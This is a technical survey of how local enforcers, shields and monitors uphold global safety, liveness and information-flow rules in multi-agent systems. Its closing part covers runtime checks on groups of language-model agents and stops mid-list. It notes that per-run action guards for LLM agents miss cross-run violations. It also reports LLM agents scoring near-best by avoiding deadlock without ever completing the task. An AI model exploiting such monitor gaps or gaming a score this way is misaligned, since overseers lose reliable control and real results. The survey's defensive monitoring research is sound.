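| Car Platoon | cars keep safe gaps | yes | 22 of 12,001 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Connector | agents keep reserved routes clear | no | 81 of 4,097 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Flatland | trains never deadlock | yes | 337 of 4,097 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Level-Based Foraging | agents never fail to lift food | yes | 390 of 4,097 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner always has a way back | only with a stricter rule for the runner | 1 of 2 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
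| RWARE warehouse | robots give way to requested deliveries | no | 16 of 1,369 | 0.96 | 1.23 |

Where ordinary local shields were possible, contracts increased the reward and brought it closer to that of the single controller. In Connector and the warehouse, local shielding was possible only with contracts. Choosing among contracts added no noticeable training time, but the training times exclude the search for contracts, which may be the harder part in larger systems. The search in Pressure Plate considered only two contracts, so that result is stronger evidence that a good contract helps than that the search can find one.

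Adalat and colleagues also proved that the best safe policy remains available if the library contains a contract that permits it. The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find such a contract or that the agents will learn the policy. Safety follows from the check on each contract, so it holds even if the search or the learning fails.

### What the shields assume about the environment

A shield can prevent only the violations its model predicts. The methods need different kinds of model, and some also need information that agents may not have.

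| Method | Model of the environment | What agents or shields must observe | Communication during an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Coarse model that covers possible violations | The joint state | At borders between shields |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2022 | Coarse model that covers every possible sequence of labels | The same label for every agent | None |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2024 | Finite model of possible transitions and observations | Each agent's own observation | None |
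| Brorholt and colleagues | Finite model, with guarantees supplied by hand | Each agent's part of the state | None |
| Yang and Yoshida | Possible transitions and observations, or a cautious approximation | Each agent's own observation | None |
| Adalat and colleagues | Finite model that is exact for the safety problem | Enough for each agent to work out its permitted actions | None |

A coarse model is often enough, because a shield against collisions does not need to predict rewards or the colour of the walls. If the model includes transitions that never occur, the shield may block more than necessary but remains sound. But if the model omits a transition that can occur, the proof no longer applies to the real system. Melcer and colleagues reported in 2022 that they wrote several versions of their environment models with subtle but serious errors before producing accurate ones.

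Researchers have also tried to learn the missing model. Xiao and colleagues train a neural network to predict how the environment responds to actions, and their shields are safe only with high probability. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn shields without a model or a safety specification, for cooperating agents that can observe the full state. According to Melcer's *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, shields can completely prevent violations when a model is available, but without one the aim is to make the agents as safe as possible.

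## Which liveness properties can local enforcers guarantee?

Shields can satisfy a rule against collisions by keeping every robot still, but standing still is not an easy way to satisfy a liveness property, which requires something to happen. Enforcers that can only block events can enforce only safety properties, because blocking never makes an event happen. This limit does not apply to enforcers that can produce events themselves, although Ligatti and colleagues report a common belief among security researchers that it applies to all program monitors, whatever they do when they detect a violation.

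### Producing the required event

European data protection law gives users a right to have their data deleted. For a computer system, the rule might be "after a deletion request, delete the data within 30 days". Hublet, Lima and colleagues distinguish between events that an enforcer can cause, suppress or only observe in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*. In their example, the enforcer can only observe requests but can cause deletions. It can therefore guarantee the rule by deleting the data itself before the deadline if the system has not.

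Hublet, Lima and colleagues point out in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* that a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B happens too" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. Suppressing A is often a poor solution. If the rule is "whenever a user requests deletion, their data is deleted", an enforcer could comply by rejecting every request, but then nobody's data would be deleted.

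With several enforcers, the one that can cause B also needs information about when B is due. Suppose one component receives deletion requests and another stores the data. The enforcer at the second component cannot delete everything as a precaution, so it needs a report of each request. Some other liveness properties require no reports. For example, if backups must happen infinitely often and extra backups do no harm, an enforcer that can start a backup can do so every hundred steps.

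That enforcer does more than the rule requires, and some excess is unavoidable. An enforcer that cannot hold events back cannot both guarantee "b eventually happens" and leave every compliant trace unchanged. If it inserts b after n steps without one, it changes compliant traces in which b would first have happened later. If it never inserts b, it fails on traces in which b never happens. The designer must accept changes to some compliant traces or set a deadline. In the policy language of *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, an enforcer can cause something to happen "eventually" only if the rule sets a finite time limit.

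An enforcer can use randomness to enforce liveness without a fixed deadline. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) presents a shield for a single agent that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities learned in training. The shield uses a graph of the possible moves to find those that make progress towards a goal, and raises their probabilities. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly it does this. In a grid world, the parameter controlled how often a robot interrupted its search for rewards to visit a required region. The shield works without the transition probabilities, but it needs the whole graph and the agent's current state, which a local enforcer may not be able to observe.

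### Why "eventually" goes unguarded

Gallay and Falcone's decentralized enforcers could make b true at any step. But F b has no bad prefixes. Under the definitions given earlier, enforcers that do nothing are therefore sound, and enforcers must do nothing to be transparent, even if b never happens.

The outcome is different when the property has a deadline. Suppose b must hold at one of the first three steps, written b ∨ X b ∨ X X b, and the system never makes b true.

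| Step | Remaining alternatives | What the enforcers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b now, or at one of the next two steps | pass the event unchanged |
| 2 | b now, or at the next step | pass the event unchanged |
| 3 | b now | make b true |

At step 3, an event without b would complete a bad prefix, so the enforcer that controls b has to make b true. It can't do so earlier without violating transparency, because the system might still have made b true by itself.

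In this model, every fact has an enforcer that can set it. That is realistic for a traffic light. But if the fact is "the customer has received an answer", changing a record from false to true achieves nothing unless the enforcer can also send an answer.

### Meeting a deadline

"Every request is answered within ten steps" is a safety property, like "green within ten minutes" on the railway. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) attributes this shift from liveness towards safety to the fact that time always moves on. However, blocking alone is not enough to enforce the property, because some enforcer has to be able to produce the answer in time, as with the delivery deadline discussed earlier.

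The enforcer in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* keeps a queue of obligations with their deadlines. It removes those that the system fulfils by itself, and causes the missing event when a deadline is about to pass. To do this reliably, it must be able to act between any two ticks of the clock. Hublet and colleagues express this as

t > s + 2c + e,

where t is the time between ticks, s is the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, c is the longest communication time in one direction, and e is the longest time the enforcer needs to compute its response.

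Separate enforcers use part of the time before a deadline to send messages to one another. Suppose enforcer 1 observes a request at step 0, its report takes up to four steps to reach enforcer 2, and enforcer 2 needs up to three steps to produce an answer. To meet a deadline of step 10, enforcer 2 has to start by step 7, which leaves its agent at least three steps after the report arrives to answer without help. If the report can take eight steps, it may arrive too late for enforcer 2 to meet the deadline.

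Enforcer 2 can also run out of time if too many requests arrive together. If it can work on only one answer at a time, it cannot guarantee answers to four simultaneous requests within ten steps. If enforcer 1 can delay requests, it could solve both problems by admitting each request to the system only when enforcer 2 is ready for it. The ten steps would start then. The customer might wait longer, though, and the rule would not limit the wait before admission.

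### Waiting for each other

Edit automata can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. The proof treats the sequence of attempted events as fixed, but with two agents, what one attempts can depend on what the other's enforcer lets through. Suppose enforcer 1 holds agent 1's payments until it observes a confirmation, and agent 2 confirms only payments it has received. When agent 1 attempts to pay, enforcer 1 waits forever for a confirmation that agent 2 never sends, because agent 2 never receives the payment.

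Enforcer 1 formally meets both requirements. Its empty output complies with the rule, and it counts as transparent because the attempted trace contains a payment without a confirmation, which violates the rule. But the confirmation is missing only because the enforcer blocked the payment, which agent 2 would otherwise have confirmed.

Abadi and Lamport (1995) describe the same problem in *Conjoining Specifications* for processes that rely on each other's guarantees. In their example, two variables, c and d, start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

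| First process's promise | Second process's promise | Does each keep its promise if the other does? | Are both promises kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c is always 0 | d is always 0 | yes | yes |
| c is eventually 1 | d is eventually 1 | yes | no, both stay at 0 |

The two processes can rely on each other in the first pair of promises because those promises are safety properties. For anything to go wrong, one process would have to break its promise first, while the other was still keeping its own. This argument does not apply to "eventually 1" because there is no moment at which a process first breaks it. The shielding contracts of Adalat and colleagues also let agents rely on one another, but every obligation in those contracts is a safety formula.

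Deadlines make the argument valid again, but they also make the promises harder to keep. Suppose each process promises that its variable will be 1 by step 5. Abadi and Lamport require a process to keep its promise until after the other has broken its own. At step 4 neither process has missed its deadline, so each must reach 1 by step 5 whether or not the other has, which the copying processes cannot do.

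In the payment example, the enforcers can escape the circle by exchanging messages first:

1. Enforcer 1 notifies enforcer 2 that a payment is waiting.
2. Enforcer 2 promises that the payment will be confirmed.
3. Enforcer 1 releases the payment.
4. Agent 2 confirms it. If agent 2 does not do so in time, enforcer 2 sends the confirmation itself.

Enforcer 2 can make this promise only if it can send confirmations. If the network loses one of the first two messages, the payment stays in the buffer, which is safe but prevents agent 1 from paying. If enforcer 2 crashes after making its promise, enforcer 1 may release a payment that nobody ever confirms.

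### Enforcers that block each other

Enforcers can also get stuck when each applies a sensible safety rule. Suppose two agents share a database and must never write to it simultaneously. Each enforcer has a flag that both enforcers can read. It raises its flag when its agent asks to write, allows the agent to start once the other flag is down, and lowers its own flag when the agent finishes. The agents can never write at the same time, because whichever enforcer raises its flag second will see the other flag up.

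| Step | Event | Flag 1 | Flag 2 | Who may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 asks | up | down | agent 1 |
| 2 | agent 2 asks before agent 1 has started | up | up | nobody |

Each enforcer now waits for the other to lower its flag. Enforcer 1 would accept a continuation in which agent 2 writes first, and enforcer 2 would accept one in which agent 1 does so, but no continuation that finishes the work is acceptable to both.

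Control theorists exclude such cases by requiring the controlled plant to be non-blocking, meaning that every trace it can produce has a continuation that completes a task. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of completed traces that the two enforcers allow, and write pre(S) for all prefixes of traces in S. The enforcers are nonconflicting if

pre(S₁) ∩ pre(S₂) = pre(S₁ ∩ S₂).

In the example, a trace is complete when both agents have finished writing. The trace *ask₁, ask₂* belongs to the left side because each enforcer alone allows some way to complete it. It does not belong to the right side because no completed trace is acceptable to both enforcers, a problem that testing each one separately would miss.

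*Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* computes each local enforcer separately and guarantees co-observability if the enforcers are nonconflicting. The enforcers are always nonconflicting if every prefix of an allowed trace also counts as complete, but then nonconflict does not guarantee that a task will be finished. No algorithm can always decide whether suitable non-blocking enforcers exist, but two given finite-state enforcers can be checked for conflict by searching their combined states.

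Non-blocking is still weaker than liveness, because it requires only that the plant can always finish, not that it does. A plant that may either finish or repeat a loop at every step is non-blocking, yet it might repeat the loop forever. If a non-blocking plant has finitely many states, it is guaranteed to finish under a fairness assumption, which is that the plant eventually takes every transition that is available infinitely often.

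### Passing a token

A token is a standard way to prevent the standoff over the database. There is exactly one token, and an enforcer lets its agent write only while the enforcer holds it. The enforcer passes the token on when its agent finishes writing, or immediately if its agent has not asked to write. If both agents ask while enforcer 1 holds the token, agent 1 writes first and agent 2 writes next.

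Giving agent 1 permanent priority would also end the standoff, but agent 2 might then wait forever if agent 1 kept asking. If n enforcers pass a token around in a fixed order, each agent waits for at most n − 1 others. But the enforcers then keep sending messages even when no agent wants to write, and an agent may have to wait for the token while the database is free.

The proof that agent 2 eventually gets to write has four steps. Each relies on a different assumption.

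| Step in the proof | Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 finishes writing | No agent writes forever | Enforcer 1 keeps the token |
| Enforcer 1 passes the token on | Enforcers do not crash and always get another chance to run | Enforcer 1 keeps the token |
| Enforcer 2 receives the token | The network delivers every message | Nobody has the token, so all writing stops |
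| Agent 2 writes | The scheduler eventually lets agent 2 act | Agent 2 never writes, although it is allowed to |

None of these failures lets both agents write at once, but an attempt to repair them can. If the enforcers replace a missing token after a time limit and the old one was only delayed, they have two tokens. A time limit is safe only if it exceeds the longest time a working enforcer and the network could take.

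The last step assumes weak fairness, which means that an action that remains possible from some point on will eventually happen. Weak fairness is enough because the token stays with enforcer 2 until agent 2 has written. With an ordinary lock, which either agent can take whenever it is free, agent 2 might get a chance to act only when agent 1 has the lock. To exclude this, the designer has to assume strong fairness, under which an action that becomes possible infinitely often will eventually happen.

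Some assumptions may turn out to be false while the system is running. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) detects when the environment breaks an assumption and automatically revises its specification. It weakens the liveness goals only when it has to, so that it can keep working, but it then guarantees less than the designer originally asked for.

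### Preventing deadlock without messages

Enforcers can sometimes avoid blocking each other without communicating, provided they follow different rules. In Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, each holds one fork and waits for the other.

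Suppose instead that even-numbered philosophers must take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. A deadlock would require every philosopher to hold the fork on the same side, which these rules make impossible. Each enforcer only has to block its philosopher's attempts to take the forks in the wrong order, which requires no information beyond that philosopher's number and which forks that philosopher holds.

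*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this ordering rule to language models as an instruction, without an enforcer. Under the default instructions, five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, deadlocked in 90% of runs when they acted simultaneously. With the rule, they never deadlocked in 20 runs. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock, but a single round left the rate at 86.7%.

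Symmetry can also cause moving robots to deadlock. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) describes a method that prevents deadlock by adjusting the robots' velocities locally. Its theorem guarantees a unique adjustment only if no two robots have identical velocities.

An enforcer can also let a deadlock occur and then undo it, if the system can recover. *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (2014) tested this approach on a simulation of the dining philosophers problem. With 900 philosophers, one version of the enforcer added about 4% to the running time.

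Enforcers that can only block actions can prevent deadlock, but the philosophers still have to pick up the forks and eat. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) reports a later experiment in which five copies of the open-weight model Mistral-Small 24B avoided deadlock in about 83% of runs but never ate. They still averaged a score of 0.827, close to the best model's 0.866, because the scoring gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock whether or not anyone ate.

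## Which hyperproperties can local enforcers guarantee?

Deadlines, tokens and buffers help enforcers with rules about one trace at a time, but a system can violate a hyperproperty even when each of its traces is acceptable on its own. Suppose customers can ask a company when it will release its next version. The testing agent knows whether the version has a security flaw, the deploying agent answers the customers, and whether there is a flaw must stay secret.

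| Run | Public question | Secret | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When is the release? | no flaw | Monday |
| 2 | When is the release? | flaw | Tuesday |

Either answer is harmless by itself, since the company may release on any day. Together, the two runs show that the answer depends on the secret, so a customer who knows how the system works can infer from "Tuesday" that there is a flaw.

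### Bad sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea of a bad prefix from one trace to several. They treat a system as the set T of all its possible traces. For a finite set M of finite traces, M ≤ T means that every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. A hyperproperty H is k-safety if, for every system T that violates H, there is a set M of at most k finite traces such that

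M ≤ T, and M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ H for every system T′.

At most k partial runs are enough to prove the violation, and no further behaviour can undo it. With k = 1, this is an ordinary safety property. The release system violates a 2-safety hyperproperty called observational determinism, which requires runs that start out looking the same to a public observer to keep looking the same.

For some rules, showing a violation can take more than two traces. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. The rule that the system must never output all k shares, even across separate runs, is k-safety. If the rule has to hold for every k, a finite set of traces can still prove any violation, but no fixed number of traces is enough for every violation.

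Versions of noninterference differ in whether a finite set of traces can prove a violation. The original version, by Goguen and Meseguer, applies to deterministic systems, in which the inputs fix the outputs. Two traces prove a violation if they have the same public inputs but different public outputs, and only one of the traces has secret inputs. Generalized noninterference also covers systems that make unpredictable choices. For any two traces t₁ and t₂, it requires a third trace with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. No finite set of traces can prove a violation of this version, because the missing trace might still appear in a later run.

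Blocking can even create a violation of this kind. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever h is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on h. If an enforcer blocked every output that differs from h, the remaining output would reveal h, even though the original system could also produce each remaining trace. Blocking cannot violate k-safety in this way, because removing traces from a compliant system never creates a bad set.

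Halting a run differs from removing it, because halting adds a trace that stops early. If an enforcer halted the release system whenever the system was about to answer "Tuesday", customers could infer the flaw from the silence. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) concludes that shutting down a system does not ensure privacy.

### Why one run is not enough

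Halting enforcers are limited to safety properties partly because they observe one execution at a time. For many hyperproperties, this restriction prevents enforcement whatever other powers the enforcer has. Let H be a hyperproperty that every system with a single trace satisfies, such as observational determinism, which holds for a single trace because a run always agrees with itself. Suppose an enforcer sees only one run, has no information about the program that produced it, and never interferes with a system that complies with H. This enforcer can never interfere with any system, because each run it sees could be the only trace of a compliant one.

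1. Take any trace t. The system whose only trace is t complies with H, so the enforcer must let t through.
2. The enforcer has the same information whenever t occurs, so it also lets t through in a system that violates H.
3. Since t could be any trace, the enforcer never intervenes and misses every violation.

Neither more computing power nor messages between local enforcers would help, since messages could at best reconstruct the global trace of the current run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to guards that check the actions of language-model agents one run at a time.

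The argument no longer applies if the enforcer can compare runs, has information about the program, or may block some compliant behaviour. *Gray-Box Monitoring of Hyperproperties with an Application to Privacy* (2021) uses information about the program to check distributed data minimization, which requires each source of data to supply no more detail than the result needs. Observing behaviour is not enough to verify this property, so the paper's tool, Minion, also uses a static verifier, which analyses code without running it. *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties* (Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to enforcers, which may have no, partial or complete information about a system's implementation.

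### Several runs or several agents

A "trace" in a hyperproperty can be a run of the whole system, as in the release example, or one agent's part of a single run. The formula can be identical in both cases. HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced, adds "for every trace" (∀π) and "for some trace" (∃π) to LTL. The rule that two traces must give the same answers for as long as they receive the same questions is

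∀π ∀π′. (answer_π = answer_π′) W (question_π ≠ question_π′).

Here a W b means that a holds until b does, or forever if b never does.

If π and π′ are runs, an enforcer has to compare the current run with earlier ones, or with runs that could have happened but did not. If they are two agents that answer customers side by side, the rule is an ordinary property of their joint trace. The agents violate it when they have received the same questions and give different answers, and the joint trace up to that point is a bad prefix. Local enforcers that exchange messages can use the methods described earlier for LTL formulas.

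With a fixed number of agents, "for every trace" is a conjunction over the agents and "for some trace" is a disjunction, which makes some hyperproperties easier to check. For example, a hyperproperty may require every trace to have a counterpart with the same public actions and no secret ones. If each trace is a separate run, a missing counterpart may still appear in a later run. But a system of five agents has only five traces, so the monitors can report a violation once they have ruled out all five as counterparts for some trace.

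Clarkson and Schneider proved a theorem that connects the two readings. Let Sᵏ be k copies of a system S running side by side. For every k-safety hyperproperty H, there is an ordinary safety property K such that

S satisfies H if and only if Sᵏ satisfies K.

A verification tool can use this before deployment to examine every combination of k runs, but an enforcer attached to k running copies observes only the combination that occurs.

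### Decentralized monitors for several traces

*Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) shows how to generate communicating monitors from a formula. The model has a fixed set of locations, each with its own trace and monitor, and every location performs one action at each step. The formulas are written in a version of the μ-calculus with quantifiers over locations. They express unlimited behaviour through recursion, using greatest fixed points for conditions that must keep holding and least fixed points for conditions that must come true after finitely many steps.

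The monitors follow the structure of the formula. The basic building block [a_π]ψ means "if location π performs a, then ψ must hold from the next step on". The monitors at the locations involved handle it as follows:

1. Each monitor observes the next action at its own location.
2. The monitor at π sends the action it observed to the others.
3. If the action was a, they all continue with ψ. Otherwise, this part of the formula holds and they answer "yes".

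The monitor at π has to send a message even if the action was not a, because the others would otherwise wait forever.

Suppose there are two locations and two actions, a and b, and the first actions must differ. The formula is

∃π ∃π′. ([a_π] false ∧ [b_π′] false),

which means that some location does not start with a and some location does not start with b. If location 1 starts with a and location 2 with b, choosing π = 2 and π′ = 1 satisfies both parts. If both start with a, no choice of π satisfies the first part, so the combined verdict is "no".

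The method covers formulas that have no least fixed points and no quantifiers inside a fixed point. A formula without least fixed points cannot require that something eventually happen unless it sets a deadline. Keeping quantifiers outside fixed points gives each monitor a fixed set of partners, but it excludes the natural way of writing "whenever one agent performs a, some other agent does too", in which the other agent can change at every step. A central monitor can check that formula, and Aceto and colleagues conjecture that decentralized monitors could check it too if they broadcast to every location. If the number of agents is known, a designer can instead name them all at the start of the formula and list the possible partners, which makes the formula longer.

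Aceto and colleagues proved that the monitors are sound and violation-complete for every formula in this fragment. Soundness means that the traces violate the formula if the monitors reach "no" and satisfy it if they reach "yes". Violation-completeness means that the monitors always reach "no" after finitely many steps if the traces violate the formula. They may never reach a verdict on traces that comply. The proof shows that the local monitors behave like a central one apart from their messages, and it assumes that they finish communicating about one step before they process the next. The theorem does not cover enforcement.

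### Comparing a run with earlier runs

If the traces are separate runs, some component must record them. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes RVHyper, a tool that stores past runs and compares each new one with them event by event. In the following example, the rule is observational determinism for an input i and an output o.

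| Step | Stored run | New run, first version | New run, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i | i | i |
| 2 | i, o | i | neither |
| Result | | violation, because the inputs match and the outputs differ | no violation, because the inputs now differ |

The hundredth run may need to be compared with each of the 99 earlier runs. If a rule compares k runs at a time, the number of combinations grows with the kth power of the number of runs. RVHyper skips redundant comparisons, such as comparing a run with itself, and when several runs begin the same way, it stores the shared part only once.

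The rule depends only on public inputs and outputs. If both pass through one component, its enforcer can check the rule from its own records without seeing the secret. If inputs arrive at one component and outputs leave from another, the two enforcers must share their observations.

However, a secret can leak even if all past runs agree. Suppose the release system gives its first customer the answer "Monday" because there is no flaw, and an enforcer then changes every later answer to "Monday". All the recorded runs agree, but if there had been a flaw on the first day, every answer would have been "Tuesday", so the first answer still revealed the secret.

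Comparing runs can also cause false alarms if a system makes random choices. A company that picks its release day by tossing a coin gives different answers in different runs without revealing anything. For such systems, Pandey and colleagues require the probability of each public output to be independent of the secret. They proved that no finite number of runs is enough to determine this with certainty for every system, so the evidence can only be statistical.

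### Enforcement as a game

Coenen and colleagues study enforcers that both compare traces and correct them. They treat enforcement as a game in which the environment chooses inputs and the enforcer chooses outputs. A history is losing if no strategy for choosing the remaining outputs guarantees compliance for all possible future inputs. The enforcer lets the system's outputs through until one would make the history losing. It then replaces that output and takes over from the system.

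Their algorithms handle HyperLTL formulas that contain only "for every trace" quantifiers and whose violations all show in a losing history. If n traces arrive in parallel and the rule compares k at a time, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It writes one copy of the rule for each way of choosing k of the n traces, with repetition allowed. The nᵏ copies together form an ordinary LTL formula.
2. It converts this formula into a parity game, played on a graph whose states carry numbers. The enforcer wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.
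3. It computes the states from which the enforcer can win, and a winning strategy.
4. At runtime, it follows the traces through the graph and intervenes when an output would leave the winning states.

The resulting enforcer is sound, and it is transparent in the sense that it never alters a history from which it can still win. Coenen and colleagues give a complexity bound that is triple-exponential in n, but nearly all the computation happens before the system starts. The table shows some of their results for observational determinism on randomly generated traces of 10,000 steps.

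| Inputs and outputs per trace | Parallel traces | Setup time | Average enforcement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.5 s | 0.014 s |
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 65.7 s | 0.524 s |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 21.2 s | 0.038 s |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 132.8 s | 0.038 s |

In another experiment, the enforcer had to ensure that a resource-sharing protocol treated two processes symmetrically, so that swapping their roles would swap their access. The setup took 313 seconds for pairs of traces but did not finish within two hours for more than two traces.

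This enforcer sees and controls all n traces. If each trace had its own enforcer with its own information, constructing the enforcers would be a distributed synthesis problem, which is undecidable when the architecture contains an information fork.

Coenen and colleagues proved that even with a single enforcer, no algorithm can always decide whether a formula with only "for every trace" quantifiers is enforceable when traces arrive one after another, with no limit on their number. The enforcer cannot change a trace that has ended, but it can use what it learned from that trace to respond differently to the same inputs later.

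The proof starts from a problem known to be undecidable, whether one fixed strategy can satisfy such a formula for all possible inputs. It adds the requirement that two sessions have the same outputs for as long as they have the same inputs. This prevents the enforcer from changing its strategy between sessions, so an algorithm for deciding enforceability would also solve the undecidable problem.

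The problem becomes decidable if the enforcer only has to complete the current session correctly, given the earlier ones. But it may then reach a session it cannot complete. For example, if a service has only two lockers and must give different customers different lockers, the enforcer can handle two customers but not a third. The algorithm also constructs a new game after every session, and its complexity grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If the part of the formula after the quantifiers is a safety property, the algorithm can reuse the winning states from the previous game.

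### One execution for each level of secrecy

An enforcer that can rerun the program can produce a second execution itself instead of waiting for a second customer to ask the same question. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens propose running a program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, the public run receives the public inputs and default values in place of the secret ones, and the enforcer releases only its public outputs. The secret run receives all the inputs, and the enforcer releases only its secret outputs.

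Suppose the default value in the release example is "no flaw", and the program also sends a private report to the developers.

| Actual secret | Original public answer | Answer from the public run | Report from the secret run |
|---|---|---|---|
| no flaw | Monday | Monday | no flaw |
| flaw | Tuesday | Monday | flaw |

Customers now always get the same answer, and the developers still get the correct report. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) defines the method for any number of levels. If p is the program and x its input, the combined output is

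ME[p](x) = ⋃ { p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ | ℓ is a level }.

Here x↓ℓ is the part of the input visible at level ℓ, and @ℓ assigns the output of the run on x↓ℓ to level ℓ. The public output cannot depend on secrets, because the run that produces it receives none.

The method is also transparent, which Barthe, Crespo and colleagues call "precise" in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*. If a program already satisfies noninterference, replacing the secrets with default values does not change its public outputs. This is consistent with the limit on enforcers that see only one run, because this enforcer can also observe the same program running on other inputs.

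An exception to the guarantee can arise when a program loops forever if a secret is missing. Its public run then never finishes, even though the original program would have finished with the secret. The method also needs a run for each combination of the secrecy labels in the input, according to *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021), so ten customers with their own labels can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs.

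Secure multi-execution suits local enforcers because each enforcer can run the copies of its own component. The ordinary messages between components need labels so that public copies receive messages only from public copies. The public copies then form a system that no secret enters, and the enforcers do not have to exchange observations. This holds as long as the secret copies cannot influence the public ones in other ways, such as by slowing down a shared processor.

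Running several copies of a program can also enforce other hyperproperties. *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs*, by Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, studies enforcers that cannot inspect a program's code. In a thesis on the same approach, Ngo found that it can enforce a broad class of safety hyperproperties for programs that always finish processing each input before accepting the next.

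Noninterference can conflict with other rules. Suppose failed tests are secret and deployments are public. Noninterference requires the same deployments whether or not a test has failed, while the deployment rule forbids deployments after a failure. If a test could fail before the first deployment, the only way to satisfy both rules is never to deploy. The usual solution is declassification, in which the designer specifies which secret information may affect public outputs. The designer could declassify the fact that a test has failed but keep the details secret. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld describe a version of the method that supports declassification.

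### Tracking labelled data

An enforcer that can neither compare runs nor rerun the program can instead enforce a stricter rule about single runs. Taint tracking attaches a label to every secret value and copies the label to any value computed from it. The rule that no labelled value may reach a public output is an ordinary safety property. Local enforcers can uphold it by sending the labels with the messages between components, so each enforcer needs to check only its own component's outputs.

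Whether this prevents leaks depends on what the enforcers track. A program can reveal a secret by using it to decide which instructions to execute, even if it never copies the secret.

| What the program does | Does it reveal the secret? | Tracking copied values | Also tracking decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the test report | yes | blocks | blocks |
| Multiplies a secret number by 0 and announces the result | no | blocks | blocks |
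| Announces Tuesday if there is a flaw, otherwise Monday | yes | allows | blocks |
| Checks for a flaw, then announces Monday in either case | no | allows | may block |

An enforcer that tracks only copied values misses the leak in the release example, because neither "Monday" nor "Tuesday" is copied from a secret value. It can prevent this leak by also labelling everything that depends on a decision involving a secret. It must label both possible answers, because blocking only "Tuesday" would again reveal the flaw. Pandey and colleagues note that such an enforcer would reject nearly every disclosure made after the program has read secret information, whether or not the disclosure reveals any of that information.

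## How are groups of language-model agents held to a global policy?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action, such as running a test or sending an email. Supervisors and shields usually rely on a model of what the system can do next, but such an agent may attempt almost anything its tools allow. Designers therefore treat the language model as a black box and check each proposed action before it takes effect.

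In a group, whether an agent's action is acceptable can depend on what other agents have done. Two designs from 2026 differ in how the check gets that information. In one, each agent decides from the messages it has received, while in the other, every agent submits its actions to a shared policy engine.

### Deciding from the messages that have arrived

The first design builds on ZipperGen, the framework from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026). Like multiparty session types, ZipperGen turns one global workflow into a local program for each agent and guarantees that the programs never deadlock. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) then added conditions about the past. Wherever the workflow branches, one agent chooses the branch by evaluating a formula.

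The formula can refer only to the causal past. An event e is in the causal past of an event f if e happened earlier at the same agent, or if a chain of messages leads from e to f. The latest visible event of agent B is the last of B's events in the causal past of the current one. Causal Past Logic has three operators for looking back from an event of agent A:

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| Y φ | φ held at A's previous event |
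| φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") | ψ held at some event of A up to now, and φ has held at every event of A after that one |
| @B(φ) | φ held at B's latest visible event |

A formula can also use @B.x to read the variable x at B's latest visible event. If no event of B is visible yet, @B(φ) is false. So a condition that requires a passed test fails when no result has arrived, while the condition "no visible failure" would succeed.

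In Bollig's main example, a test runner and a security agent examine a code change, and a committer decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge only if both reviewers' latest visible states concern the proposed version of the code. For the tests, it also requires

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The test runner sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts testing a new version, so a pass for an old version cannot justify merging a new one. The condition on the security agent has the same form.

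To evaluate these formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many events of every agent are in its causal past. It also keeps a table with the truth value of each part of the formulas, and the variables they need, at every other agent's latest visible event. All messages carry the sender's clock and table. When a message arrives, the receiver's monitor does the following:

1. It compares the two clocks. Wherever the message has a higher count for some agent, the monitor copies that agent's entries from the message's table.
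2. It keeps the higher count for each agent, then adds one to its own agent's count for the event of receiving the message.
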